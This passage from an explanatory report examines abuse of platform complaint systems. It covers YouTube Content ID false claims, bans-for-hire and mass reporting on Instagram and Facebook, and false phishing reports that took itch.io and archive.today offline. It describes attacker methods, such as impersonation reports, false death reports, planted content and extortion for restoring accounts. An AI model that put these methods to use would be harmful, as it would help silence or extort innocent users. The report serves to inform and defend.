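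Brady settled in October 2019, about two months after YouTube sued. He agreed to pay $25,000, accepted an injunction against further false claims and apologized for sending "dozens" of false notices. The case never went to trial, so no court ruled on the extortion or the swatting. YouTube said it would give the money to a nonprofit, and it isn't clear whether the targets received anything.

### Musicians accused of copying themselves

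The evidence is weak in two 2026 cases that at first appear to show a new kind of abuse, in which someone makes an AI copy of a song and uses it to claim the original.

Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina, found AI-generated covers of her songs on her Spotify profile in January. On 25 March, someone using the name "Murphy Rider" uploaded videos to YouTube through Vydia, a music distributor with Content ID access, but never made them public. Those videos were the basis for copyright claims against several of Campbell's own. YouTube told her she was now sharing revenue with the "copyright owners" of the music in her video of "Darling Corey". The songs are in the public domain, so the only rights anyone could own were those to the recordings, which belonged to Campbell.

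Roy LaManna, Vydia's founder, says the two incidents were unrelated. In Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026), he argues that an AI imitation can't trigger a claim because Content ID needs an exact match. He suspects someone noticed Campbell had never registered her recordings and registered them before she did. Vydia released the claims and banned the user.

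LaManna has an obvious interest in the matter, and "exact" is too strong. YouTube says it keeps adapting Content ID to catch disguised copies, such as those with shifted pitch, while trying not to match works that are merely similar. The system might still match a very close AI imitation by mistake. Still, LaManna's explanation is simpler, because someone who already has the real recording doesn't need a machine to imitate it.

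In October 2026, YouTube removed Samantha Shokin's recording of a Bulgarian folk song, "Bre Petrunko", after a removal request from Media Nov Records. Shokin had recorded the song during the pandemic, and her video had about 125,000 views. Media Nov Records told reporters it runs 500 channels, which Gault (2026), in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, describes as full of AI-generated material. YouTube rejected both of Shokin's counter-notices, saying it was unclear whether she had a valid reason to send them.

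After Gault contacted Media Nov, the company asked Shokin to prove she owned the recording, then withdrew its request minutes later. It said the video had received no views. Her video came back about a day later, according to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026). Media Nov also said it held rights connected with a Bulgarian composer's arrangement of the song, but never said which work in its catalog had led to the complaint.

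No AI copy of Shokin's song has turned up, and the complaint may have a more ordinary cause. A company had been selling her voice in a sample pack without her knowledge, and dozens of dance tracks used it. If Media Nov's catalog included one of those tracks, matching software could have mistaken her original for a copy of it. YouTube lists songs built on a licensed beat among the usual sources of honest but invalid claims. The complaint would then be an error, though Media Nov's shifting explanations give little reason for confidence.

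On 4 December 2026, YouTube started rolling out a tool that finds AI imitations of a participating artist's singing voice and lets the artist request their removal (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). The tool might have helped Campbell if the fake covers had been on YouTube, but it wouldn't have stopped a stranger from claiming her real recordings.

### What the low dispute rate means

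Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 Content ID claims in 2025, or 0.51% of the total, and won 67.42% of those disputes. They therefore won about 8.7 million disputes, equal to about 0.35% of all claims. If everyone with a good case had disputed, about one in 300 claims would be wrong. If only one in ten had, the error rate would be around 3.5%, or 87 million wrong claims a year. These estimates are rough because an uploader also wins when the partner who made the claim doesn't reply.

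According to EFF, YouTube's first transparency report, covering early 2021, treated the low dispute rate as a sign that mistakes were rare. EFF thinks creators are too afraid to dispute claims. A dispute can lead to a removal request, which can lead to a strike, and creators who get strikes can lose their channels. Creators told EFF that no other site could replace YouTube's audience. One music reviewer accepted every claim and gave up most or all of the direct income from the videos.

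YouTube has published a full count of what happened to the claims from the second half of 2023, which shows where uploaders stopped fighting.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 1,016,137,305 |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 |
| Disputes that uploaders lost | 1,405,147 |
| Appeals, including 94,343 that skipped the dispute stage | 179,008 |
| Appeals that uploaders lost | 81,833 |
| Removals after a lost appeal | 13,486 |
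| Counter-notices | 2,996 |

Uploaders who lost a dispute gave up 94% of the time, even though most appeals succeeded. In 84% of failed appeals, the uploader canceled the appeal or deleted the video. A strike becomes a real risk at these points, so the pattern fits EFF's account. But people who knew they had copied something would also back down at these points.

Interviews also support EFF. Most of the creators interviewed for *We Learn Through Mistakes* (Dergacheva and Katzenbach, 2023) censored themselves, avoided some material or adjusted their work before posting it. They feared punishment and couldn't use the appeal process. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) describes public complaints as one of the main ways creators push back. Publicity is also what worked for Shokin. Neither study can show how many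 valid disputes go unfiled.

Some evidence supports YouTube's position. In late 2023, uploaders disputed 0.97% of the claims that partners made manually and 0.42% of automatic claims. Uploaders have the same fear of disputing both kinds, so the gap suggests that they dispute more often when claims are worse. Partners also use manual claims for the videos that are hardest for software to handle, which probably explains part of the difference.

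Many uploaders may not care enough to dispute a Content ID claim. In 2025, uploaders sent counter-notices against 9.9% of removals made through the public webform, about nineteen times the dispute rate for Content ID claims, even though a counter-notice is scarier to send than a dispute. A removal takes down the whole video, while most claims only divert its ad revenue, which may be a few cents for a home video. The webform also attracts more false requests, so indifference can't explain the entire gap.

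An outside test does not depend on which uploaders choose to dispute claims. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos privately and compared Content ID's response with the copyright status of the music. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. The researchers attribute the wrongful claims to "copyright trolls", although a careless partner can produce the same result.

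The researchers chose what to upload, so their 45% is not the share of all YouTube claims that are wrong. Most claims probably concern popular commercial music, where the claimant's ownership is seldom in doubt. But the test shows that Content ID can make many mistakes on some kinds of music without the overall dispute rate reflecting them. EFF is right that the low rate is poor evidence of accuracy, even if fear is only part of the reason.

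### What restricted access prevents

YouTube gave 7,626 rights holders access to Content ID in 2025, and 4,454 of them used it. The public webform had 295,531 users. The form received just over three million requests in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. At that volume, a 6% abuse rate comes to about 180,000 abusive requests a year.

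Restricting access keeps most of those people away from a far more powerful tool. A false webform request affects one video or a handful, but a false reference file matches every upload that contains the same material, including new ones, so it can block thousands of videos or take their earnings. An approved partner can therefore cause a great deal of trouble with one careless upload, as the news channel did with the NASA footage.

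YouTube's staff and software look for reference files that seem to be causing problems and ask the partner to cut the doubtful part, withdraw the file or request another review. If the partner doesn't answer, YouTube removes the file and releases every claim based on it. This should work best against files that match videos on many unrelated channels, because a false file that matches only one obscure singer's videos is much harder to notice.

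The webform's abuse rate is more than ten times that of YouTube's other removal tools, but this is weaker evidence for restricting access than it seems. The comparison covers only removal requests, so it doesn't measure how many Content ID claims falsely assert ownership. YouTube can also vet its partners without knowing much about their customers. MediaMuv and "Murphy Rider", for example, both gained access through a company that already had it.

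The restriction on Content ID access even helps create targets. Musicians without direct access have to go through a distributor or leave their recordings out of the system, and anyone can claim a recording that nobody has registered. MediaMuv looked for such recordings. Bechtold and colleagues blame YouTube's access rules for most of the imbalance they found between major and independent labels. Opening Content ID to everyone would close that gap, but it would also give access to the people behind those 180,000 false requests.

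## Mass reporting and account bans

YouTube can choose who gets to use Content ID, but social networks have to let every user report posts, because someone who receives a death threat must be able to complain at once. People can use the same "report" button against a critic or competitor, and a successful complaint may get the target's whole account banned rather than one post removed. A banned user can lose years of work, every follower and, if they sell through the account, their income. Most of the published evidence concerns Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns.

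### From report to ban

A user who reports a post or an account picks a category, such as spam, impersonation, self-harm or child exploitation. The choice largely determines which rule the platform checks and how quickly. Software scores the report, then dismisses it, acts on it or passes it to a person. According to *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), Meta announced in March 2026 that AI systems would make more of these decisions and that people would concentrate on the most critical ones, such as appeals against bans.

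When someone reports a whole account, Meta looks at its name, profile picture, past penalties and a limited number of recent posts, according to *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. One grave violation, such as child sexual exploitation or a credible threat of violence, is enough for a permanent ban, an approach the Board calls "one and done". For lesser violations, Meta removes the post and may add a strike to the account. A first strike usually brings only a warning, and strikes expire after a year, but Meta permanently bans accounts that collect enough of them.

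Facebook has several penalties before a permanent ban, including suspensions of increasing length, but Instagram has almost none. Meta told the Oversight Board that the only restriction it places on repeat offenders on Instagram is to stop them from broadcasting live, a feature open to users with more than 1,000 followers. The next step is a permanent ban. Users would struggle to work out which penalty they face, because one Meta page puts the threshold for a 30-day posting restriction at five strikes and another puts it at ten.

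An attacker who relies on strikes needs the platform to make several wrong decisions within a year, but a single wrong decision is enough if the report alleges a grave category of violation. A ban can also spread to linked accounts. Ströbele Romero describes how Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, lost the Instagram accounts of a podcast and an equipment rental business in May 2026 because Meta had banned the Facebook account connected to them, for reasons he never learned.

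### Three methods

People often call any malicious ban "mass reporting", but attackers use at least three methods, and they exploit different weaknesses.

In mass reporting, a group, or one person with many accounts, files many complaints against the same target. The method works if the platform treats the number of complaints as evidence of a violation, or if one of the many resulting checks wrongly finds one.

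A single false report may be enough to get an account banned if it is filed under the right category. Motherboard's 2021 article *Scammer Service Will Ban Anyone From Instagram for $60* describes the method of a ban seller who called himself War. He gave a verified account the target's name, photo and biography, then reported the target as an impostor. "I report them for impersonation once and boom, they are gone," he said. The disguised account is forged evidence, like a backdated copy of a news article. A reviewer who compares the two accounts will find that they match, and the verification badge will suggest that the target's account is the fake.

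Attackers also file false death reports, because Instagram locks the account of a user who has died. In 2021 someone used this tactic to lock the account of Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, for about an hour. A person who used to get accounts banned told Motherboard that ordinary users could wait days or weeks to get back in. Instagram replied that it hires investigators to detect such tactics and make them harder to use.

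The third method is to plant banned material. The attacker hijacks an account and posts something offensive from it, so the platform finds a real violation and punishes the wrong person. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2023 that one seller of bans sometimes did this. To protect the victim, the platform would have to check who controlled the account when the material was posted. A more accurate image detector wouldn't help, because the detector already classifies the image correctly.

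Hijacking an account can also get its owner banned, even if the hijackers didn't intend it. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells a New York Times report about Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. This is consistent with the hackers planting the material to get her banned, but they may have wanted the accounts for another purpose and broken the rules in the process.

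### Bans for hire

War charged $60 per ban. Another listing Motherboard found offered bans for 5 to 30 euros, depending on the number of followers. War said he had made a five-figure sum in under a month and that the work was close to a full-time job. At $60 each, that would require at least 167 bans, or more than five a day. The claim is possible, but it came from someone advertising a service.

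One victim, who uses the name flanvel, received an offer to restore an account for $3,500 to $4,000, with $1,500 up front. The full price was roughly 60 times what War charged for a ban, so a seller could afford to ban people cheaply, or even for free, if some of them paid to return. Flanvel said the accounts behind the attack and the account offering the restoration all followed each other on Instagram, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove that they shared the money.

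*The Insta-mafia* (Kayser-Bril, 2021), an investigation for the research group AlgorithmWatch, describes another way to profit from reporting accounts. A group of teenagers in the Middle East used simple scripts to report people on Instagram for spam, impersonation or self-harm. A 16-year-old member said he then stole the suspended accounts through the company's process for restoring them to their owners. He said he would email Instagram claiming to own an account, and the company would ask for a photo of him holding a handwritten code, then give him the account, which he could sell for $20 to $50.

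ProPublica investigated a seller known as OBN, who wrote that he had made "about $300k just off banning and unbanning pages". More than half a dozen people, with over 45 million followers between them, told ProPublica they had lost their accounts shortly after OBN threatened them. He charged as much as $5,000 to reactivate an account and sometimes got it banned again. Kay Jenkins, a model and real estate agent in Miami, paid him for help and then turned to a man she believed was his contact at Meta, who was also OBN. She lost more than $10,000 in all.

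Meta acknowledged that OBN had some short-term success but said he had mostly lied about being able to ban and restore accounts. This is plausible, because Meta bans many people for other reasons and a seller can take credit afterwards. A threat made before the ban is better evidence that the seller caused it. Kristian Murphy, a music manager with more than 300,000 followers, received a threat around midnight and woke up to find his account disabled. OBN may have exaggerated his income, but he seems to have been able to get some accounts banned.

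Sellers also chose vulnerable targets. Many of OBN's victims posted pictures close to the limit of what Instagram allows, so a malicious report might be accurate and lead a reviewer to a violation that nobody had reported before.

The trade continued in 2026. Bradbury (2026), in *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment*, describes fraudulent copyright complaints that got people's Instagram accounts suspended until they paid the complainant to withdraw. YouTube accused Christopher Brady of running the same kind of extortion scheme on its platform in 2019. One Instagram victim, with more than 1.5 million followers, had to pay $50, according to The News International's *Instagram creators hit by new fake copyright strike scam* (2026).

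### Campaigns against activists

In July 2021 Facebook removed a Vietnamese group called "E47", which had mobilized its members to report posts they disliked, according to Pearson's *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists*. That December, Meta removed a separate network that had falsely reported critics of the Vietnamese government. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) says the network's members filed hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against their targets. Most of its accounts were real people's accounts or duplicates of them.

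Meta's fuller description of the network shows that its members often changed the name and gender on fake accounts to resemble a target. Impersonation was also among their most common complaints, so they were combining mass reporting with War's method. Meta didn't say how many of the complaints succeeded. According to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government*, the Vietnamese government falsely claimed that the accounts Meta had removed belonged to "anti-state" elements.

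A Pakistani group studied by Kayser-Bril sold $10 licenses to a browser extension for mass reporting on Facebook and updated its list of targets about twice a month. He counted about 400 targets in forty countries, including members of the Ahmadiyya religious movement, Baloch and Pashtun separatists, atheists, feminists and journalists. One target, an atheist in Belfast, said Facebook had blocked hundreds of his posts over seven years. He couldn't tell whether this group was responsible, because Facebook doesn't tell people who reported them.

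There is little recent evidence of political mass reporting. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has sections on fraud, influence operations, terrorism, spyware and the misuse of AI, but none on mass reporting. Either Meta found fewer mass-reporting networks or it stopped giving them a section. Meta also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell once they had aged. Someone could use accounts like these to file complaints that appear to come from unrelated people, but Meta treats the network as a fraud case and doesn't link it to false reports.

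### Whether volume alone works

Meta has long told users on its help pages that the number of reports does not determine whether it removes something. It also told Kayser-Bril that it had invested heavily in detecting coordinated or automated reporting. A short calculation shows why a platform might want to count reports and why doing so is risky.

Suppose 1% of accounts break a certain rule, and users are five times as likely to report a violator as an innocent account. The odds that an account is guilty start at 1 to 99. Under Bayes' rule, each independent report multiplies them by five, so after *n* reports

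$$\text{odds of guilt} = \frac{1}{99} \times 5^{n}$$

Five independent reports raise the probability that the person broke a rule from 1% to 97%, or odds of about 32 to 1. If one person files all five through different accounts, they count as one report, and the probability is only about 5%. If a gang files them against someone it dislikes, and would have done so whether or not the person had broken a rule, they carry no information and the probability stays at 1%, but the platform receives five reports in all three cases.

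Even rare attacks can make report counts a much less reliable sign of guilt. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 accounts are violators, that ten of those violators each draw five honest reports, and that fewer than one innocent account draws five honest but mistaken reports. If a gang then targets one account in every thousand with five reports that look unrelated, it hits about ten innocent people, and the chance that an account with five reports is guilty falls from 97% to about 50%.

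A platform therefore has good reason to check the content rather than count complaints, or to give less weight to reporters with a bad record. But a platform that ignores the count is still vulnerable. One honest-looking report raises the probability of guilt to 5%, well above the imaginary web host's 1% removal threshold. If a platform sets a threshold that low for child exploitation, where missing a real case is terrible, a single false report could be enough to trigger a removal.

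Most of the evidence that mass reporting gets accounts banned comes from people who did it. Kayser-Bril writes that Facebook suspended accounts after several scripted reports, and the teenagers posted their successes daily. But they also chose which category to report under, so the bans don't show that the number of reports made the difference, and War said he needed only one report. A free script that Motherboard found stopped after about 40 reports to avoid a limit on Instagram, which suggests that its author believed Instagram restricted repeated reporting.

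Reporting many posts could also work even if the platform ignores the number of reports. If reviewers wrongly find a violation in 1% of innocent posts, a group that reports 300 of someone's posts can expect about three wrongful removals, some of which may bring strikes. Meta could truthfully say that the number of reports had not influenced any of those decisions. Meta does limit the damage by not issuing strikes for most violations in posts more than 90 days old.

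Nobody seems to have published a controlled test, such as one that reported matched innocent accounts once, ten times and a hundred times. The closest thing in Kayser-Bril's investigation is an experiment by one Instagram user, whose posts disappeared from the "explore" tab after someone reported her. On the available evidence, Meta's statement is probably true of most individual decisions. The best-documented methods for getting an innocent account banned depend more on a false identity or a hijacked login than on many people reporting the account.

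### The 2025 ban wave

In mid-2025, large numbers of Instagram and Facebook users said Meta had wrongly banned them, many for alleged child sexual exploitation. Meta admitted that it had suspended some Facebook groups in error but denied a wider problem with accounts.

The Oversight Board later received more than 750 valid public comments on account bans, largely from users who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. The Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) shows that comments closed on 3 February 2026, so most of these bans probably date from 2025 or earlier.

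A faulty detector, false reports or hijacked accounts could have caused the bans. Some commenters said that strangers had taken over their accounts before the ban. These cases can look identical from outside because the user gets a notice that cites a broad rule, often without naming a post, and the appeal fails.

The pattern favors detector error as the main cause. Attackers usually have a reason to pick a target, and they often contact the target to make a threat or offer to restore the account. A surge of bans under the same rule, against unrelated people in many countries, looks more like a software problem. But this is an inference from complaints, and people whom Meta banned correctly can complain too. Ban sellers could also still have been behind some of the cases. Only Meta can see whether a report came before each ban, who filed it and whether the login had changed.

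A platform's public explanation may not establish why an account was removed. On 17 October 2026, Instagram took down the account of No Kings, an American protest movement against President Trump, for about 90 minutes during a national day of protest. Meta apologized and blamed automated systems that react to accounts posting, sharing or commenting very frequently. The group replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that Meta's spokesman then gave a different reason, saying security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles and posts in intense bursts. Neither explanation involved user reports, and outsiders could not check either one.

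### The Oversight Board's account decision

On 4 June 2026 the Board published its first decision on a permanent account ban. Meta had banned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers, mainly over two posts that showed a bullseye on a journalist's face. The Board agreed with the ban but criticized how Meta had reached it. Meta had not reviewed either threat promptly, and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board noted that a user without such contacts would have had no recourse. Meta can't protect innocent users simply by taking reports less seriously, because that would leave people like this journalist exposed to threats.

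The Oversight Board also wants companies to tell people who lose accounts which rule they broke and what part automation played, and to let them give written reasons for an appeal. Some commenters said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board argues that an appeal is not effective if it reruns the same automated process on the same information. It asks companies to prioritize borderline cases for human review, especially where one violation is enough for a ban. It also suggests long but temporary suspensions instead of permanent bans in some serious cases.

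A user's written explanation may matter most when an attacker has planted a post or copied the user's profile. Reviewing the post again will confirm the violation, but the explanation can at least prompt a reviewer to check for a hijacking.

According to Constantin, a Meta spokesman said that the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools were responsible for the five bans the New York Times had asked about. Meta may be right about the average case, but average performance is a poor guide to the particular cases the system gets wrong, which are the ones that people who sell bans look for.

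MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports that Meta welcomed the Board's decision. But complaints about Meta's appeals continued. Ströbele Romero asked in October whether Meta guarantees that a person reviews each appeal, and got no answer to that question. When Soza Martínez followed the link to appeal, a message said Meta was already reviewing his documents, although he hadn't sent any. The founder of PRAZZLE Arts, an artists' platform run from Hamburg, paid for Meta's premium subscriptions to reach a human being, but the one person she spoke to couldn't help.

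The Board has little power to change this. It treated the case as a pilot and made no formal recommendations. Its rules also don't let ordinary users appeal to it over a lost account. Users in the EU can take a ban to an outside dispute body, but the body's decision doesn't bind the platform. Germany's digital services regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, most commonly about restrictions without proper reasons, according to InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026).

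The Board also wants platforms to publish how many accounts they ban, with a separate figure for bans based on a single violation. To learn how many of those single-violation bans began with a malicious report, Meta would also have to investigate the people who filed the reports.

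## False abuse reports against domains and hosting

Someone banned from Instagram can still publish on their own website, but that website depends on several companies, all of which accept abuse reports, or complaints that a customer is doing harm. These reports commonly allege phishing, which is tricking people into revealing passwords or card numbers, often with a copy of a bank's login page. A false abuse report can do more damage than a false copyright notice because some of these companies cannot remove just one page.

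### Who can switch off a website

The host stores the site's pages on a server. The registrar sells the owner a domain name, such as example.com, and the registry keeps the master list of names with the same ending, such as .com or .org. When someone types the name into a browser, a name-lookup service finds the server's numerical address. Internet providers usually run this service for their customers, though people can choose a different one. This system of names and lookups is called the domain name system, or DNS.

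| Company | What it can switch off | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| Host | One page, one customer's site or a whole server | Everyone |
| Registrar or registry | The whole domain name | Nearly everyone |
| Name-lookup service | The whole name or one part of it | Its own users |

Many sites give each user a subdomain, such as mara.example.com. If Mara's page is the problem, the host can delete it. The registrar controls only example.com, so suspending that name also cuts off every other user. Suspension also stops email sent to the domain, according to the *Advisory* from the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system and sets rules for registrars.

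ARTICLE 19 (2026), a free-expression group, interviewed 35 people from registries, registrars, industry associations and civil society. One interviewee compared moderating content through domain names to "using a sledgehammer when you need a screwdriver". Owners may not realize that their domain has been disabled. In 2020, India's registry disabled the domains of youth groups campaigning against a proposed environmental rule. The groups received no warning, and one thought its server had failed.

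### How one page took itch.io offline

Itch.io is a marketplace with more than 200,000 independent video games. In late 2024, a user made a page there about Funko Fusion, a game based on the toy company Funko's figurines. Itch.io's founder, Leaf Corcoran, described it as a fan page with screenshots and links to the game's official site. Funko said the page imitated that site.

Funko used BrandShield to look for misuse of its brand, and BrandShield's AI software flagged the itch.io page. BrandShield's chief executive, Yoav Keren, told Warren that the company's security staff and lawyers decide what to do about such findings (*Itch.io went offline due to a ‘trash AI-powered’ phishing report*, 2024). BrandShield reported the page to itch.io's host, Linode, and its registrar, iwantmyname. Corcoran said both reports alleged "fraud and phishing" (*Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault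 itch.io was taken offline*, Video Games Chronicle, 2024).

Corcoran says he removed the page, disabled the user's account and told both companies. Linode closed the case, but iwantmyname did not reply. The domain stopped working at about 2 a.m. Eastern time on Monday, 9 December, five or six days after the reports. Corcoran emailed the registrar, got no answer and complained on social media. The site came back at about 7 a.m. Its servers had been running throughout, and people who knew the numerical address could still reach it, according to Techdirt's *IP Slapstick*.

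The registrar blamed itch.io for not replying, saying it had restored the domain after its customer "finally responded to our notice", PinkNews (2024) reports. The registrar's owner later told Corcoran that his first reply had never arrived, according to Slashdot's *Protecting 'Funko' Brand, AI-Powered 'BrandShield' Knocks Itch.io Offline After Questionable Registrar Communications*. Corcoran suspects that software suspended the domain after a set number of days because nobody had closed the case, and says he got no final warning. A quick look at the reported address would have shown that the page was gone.

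BrandShield said it had asked for the removal of one page and that the service providers had chosen to take down the site. Funko also said it had never requested a takedown of the whole platform. Both statements may be true, but neither explains the allegation of phishing. BrandShield told Gizmodo (*Indie Game Platform Itch.io Says Its Domain Was Nuked*) that its AI had correctly identified infringing content, but infringement is a different accusation from phishing. A copy of an official site can be part of a phishing scheme, but neither company said in its statement that this page asked visitors for passwords or payment details.

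The phishing label probably mattered, because an allegation of phishing calls for quick action, whereas ARTICLE 19 found that registries and registrars typically refer trademark complaints to a separate dispute procedure. Corcoran called BrandShield "the malicious actor" and thinks it chose the more serious accusation to speed things up. But he is guessing at the company's motives, and somebody who carelessly picked the wrong category would have produced the same report. The case shows that the report was mistaken or overbroad, but it doesn't prove malice.

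Even so, the incident suggests how little a malicious reporter would need. Two reports about one page, followed by one missed email, closed a large marketplace for about five hours, without anyone forging a document or hijacking an account. On a site that accepts uploads from strangers, an attacker could also post a real phishing page and then report it. The report would be accurate, as are reports of the banned material that attackers plant on hijacked Instagram accounts.

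An attacker couldn't count on success, though. Linode received the same accusation and left the site alone, and the registrar presumably would have too if it had read Corcoran's reply. But reports take little effort to send, so an attacker could keep trying, or file one just before a holiday, when the owner is less likely to answer in time.

### The complaints against archive.today

The evidence of deliberate deception is stronger in a campaign against archive.today, which saves copies of web pages at its users' request. These copies preserve pages that might otherwise disappear, but they also let people read articles without paying, which has made the site unpopular with publishers.

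In late October 2025, a French group called the Web Abuse Association Defense (WAAD) demanded that AdGuard block archive.today. AdGuard runs a name-lookup service that filters out advertisements. WAAD claimed that archive.today had refused to remove illegal material since 2023, then made what AdGuard considered direct threats. AdGuard says in *Behind the complaints* that it took legal advice and learned that French law might require it to block the site, at least for users in France.

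AdGuard blocked archive.today. A Privacy Guides forum thread, *Adguard DNS is blocking archive.today due to legal requests from the EU*, quotes AdGuard's chief technology officer repeating as fact that the site hosted child sexual abuse material and refused to remove it. But when AdGuard contacted archive.today, the site replied within hours, removed the material, and said nobody had told it about those pages before.

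AdGuard then looked into WAAD. The group's head had said its correspondence with archive.today began with an official record of the material made in 2023. But the records WAAD supplied dated from August 2025, and the group had registered only in late winter or spring of that year. People can apparently register such an association in France online without proving their identity. Archive.today also shared a similar complaint that seemed to come from a real lawyer. The sender had registered a domain containing the lawyer's surname and redirected it to the lawyer's actual website.

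The illegal material was real, so an intermediary that checked the reported pages would have confirmed it was there. The complainant apparently lied about its identity and in claiming that archive.today had ignored earlier requests. That claim was crucial because there is little reason to block a whole site that removes illegal pages when asked. Anyone can ask archive.today to save a page, so a complainant could also plant illegal material, but there is no evidence that anyone did so here.

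Nobody appears to have publicly identified the people behind WAAD. AdGuard said it would file a complaint with the French police, but no result seems to be public. The FBI was also seeking information about archive.today's owner through a subpoena to the site's registrar, Tucows. CyberInsider reports that archive.today published the subpoena on 30 October 2025 and that it does not specify the target of the investigation. AdGuard found the timing suspicious but could not show any connection with WAAD.

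Later allegations against archive.today give some reason to doubt its claim that it had never received earlier notices, for which its word is the only evidence. They don't affect the dates on WAAD's documents. Tom's Hardware's *Archive today allegedly leads bizarre DDoS campaign against security blogger* describes allegations that archive.today attacked the website of a blogger named Patokallio, who had written about its operator in 2023. In January 2026, someone using what was probably an alias also filed a privacy complaint against that blog.

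### What ICANN requires of registrars

Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars to act promptly once they have "actionable evidence" that someone is using a domain for DNS abuse. ICANN limits "DNS abuse" to phishing, malware, networks of hijacked computers, redirecting visitors to fraudulent sites, and spam that helps deliver any of these.

Evidence is actionable if it lets the registrar reasonably determine that the abuse is happening. For example, ICANN suggests a screenshot of a phishing attempt that shows which institution it imitates, along with the full web address. Screenshots are easy to forge, and so is some network traffic, such as the spoofed scans that got Tor servers suspended. But ICANN also expects registrars to investigate for themselves, using information they can reasonably get, such as the contents of the reported page and the customer's account activity.

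The registrar must also consider the damage a suspension would do to innocent people. In one ICANN example, a domain registered five days ago contains nothing but a fake bank login page, and the registrar suspends it within two business days. In another, a car dealership's three-year-old domain has a phishing page on one franchisee's subdomain. The registrar leaves the domain running and gives the dealership a deadline to remove the page.

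Itch.io's situation was much closer to the second example, and the owner had already removed the page. But ICANN's duties didn't formally apply, because they cover generic endings such as .com, and .io is a country-code ending assigned to the British Indian Ocean Territory. Country-code registries set their own rules, and some have not published a definition of abuse.

The 2024 rules do little to deter false reports. Registrars can reject a report if the evidence doesn't support it, but the rules set no penalty for lying. Registrars that take reports through a web form can't require people to log in first, which helps fraud victims report a fake bank quickly but also makes it easier to report anonymously.

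ICANN's contracts also don't guarantee an appeal. One person in the industry told ARTICLE 19 that nothing in them requires a registrar or registry to provide a contact "where a registrant can say ‘I think you got this wrong’". National law can sometimes punish people who knowingly file false reports. The French law cited in the complaints about archive.today provides for a year in prison and a €15,000 fine, but the police would first have to find the sender.

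ICANN mainly enforces the new rules against registrars and registries that do too little. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026) reports 463 investigations between April 2024 and 5 December 2025, most of which started with outside complaints or routine audits. By June 2026 the total was nearly 530, and the investigations had contributed to action against more than 25,000 domains, according to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*. A registrar that keeps ignoring valid reports can lose the accreditation it needs to do business, but ICANN seems to have no comparable penalty for wrongly suspending a customer.

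This imbalance resembles the one in copyright law but is less severe. A registrar can defend not suspending a domain by pointing to the harm that suspension would cause. Some operators also tend to be cautious about suspending domains. According to one of ARTICLE 19's interviewees, most registries based in the EU won't suspend a domain at the request of a lawyer or a member of the public if the law is unclear. The registry for .org has a public appeals process.

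Few figures show how often registrars suspend legitimate domains. NiceNIC (2026), itself a registrar, says it received 28,176 complaints about 10,314 domains in April 2026 and suspended 8,160 of those domains, or 79.1%. It says the evidence met the required threshold in those cases. The high suspension rate could mean that most reports were accurate or that NiceNIC was easy to persuade. If 1% of the suspended domains were legitimate, NiceNIC would have wrongly suspended about 82 that month.

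A proposed rule could make false reports more harmful. Realtime Register, a registrar in the ICANN working group on the subject, says the group is considering whether evidence of abuse on one domain should lead registrars to investigate associated domains. This would help registrars catch criminals who buy domains in bulk. But a convincing false report about one domain could also put an innocent customer's other domains under investigation, though that would not necessarily lead to their suspension.

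### The case for acting quickly

*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest et al., 2020) tracked visits to phishing pages over a year and found that the average campaign lasted 21 hours from its start to its last victim. NiceNIC's average response time in April 2026 was two days. At that pace, many campaigns would be over before the registrar acted, although a suspension could still stop criminals from using the domain again.

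Defenders can also point to how much abuse stays online. Interisle Consulting Group's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) describes gangs that registered hundreds of thousands of domains for phishing, malware and scams. It found that registrars and registries had suspended only small percentages of the domains on security companies' and researchers' blocklists. Blocklist entries are also accusations, but even if a fair number of them were wrong, a great many harmful domains would still be operating.

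Some registrars seem to do little about abuse. *Half of registrar's domains are abusive, ICANN says* (Murphy, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the Bulgarian registrar MainReg had received a breach notice for allegedly being unwilling to investigate abuse reports. More than half of its domains were abusive, according to the notice. The phishing domains that registrars leave running probably far outnumber the innocent domains they wrongly suspend.

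These are good reasons to quickly suspend a five-day-old domain that contains only a fake bank login, but not an established site with thousands of users. The suspension of itch.io came days after the report, when the page was already gone, so it protected nobody. A registrar can check a domain's age in seconds, and an outsider can't easily fake it. Criminals do break into old websites to plant phishing pages, but the host or owner can remove only those pages.

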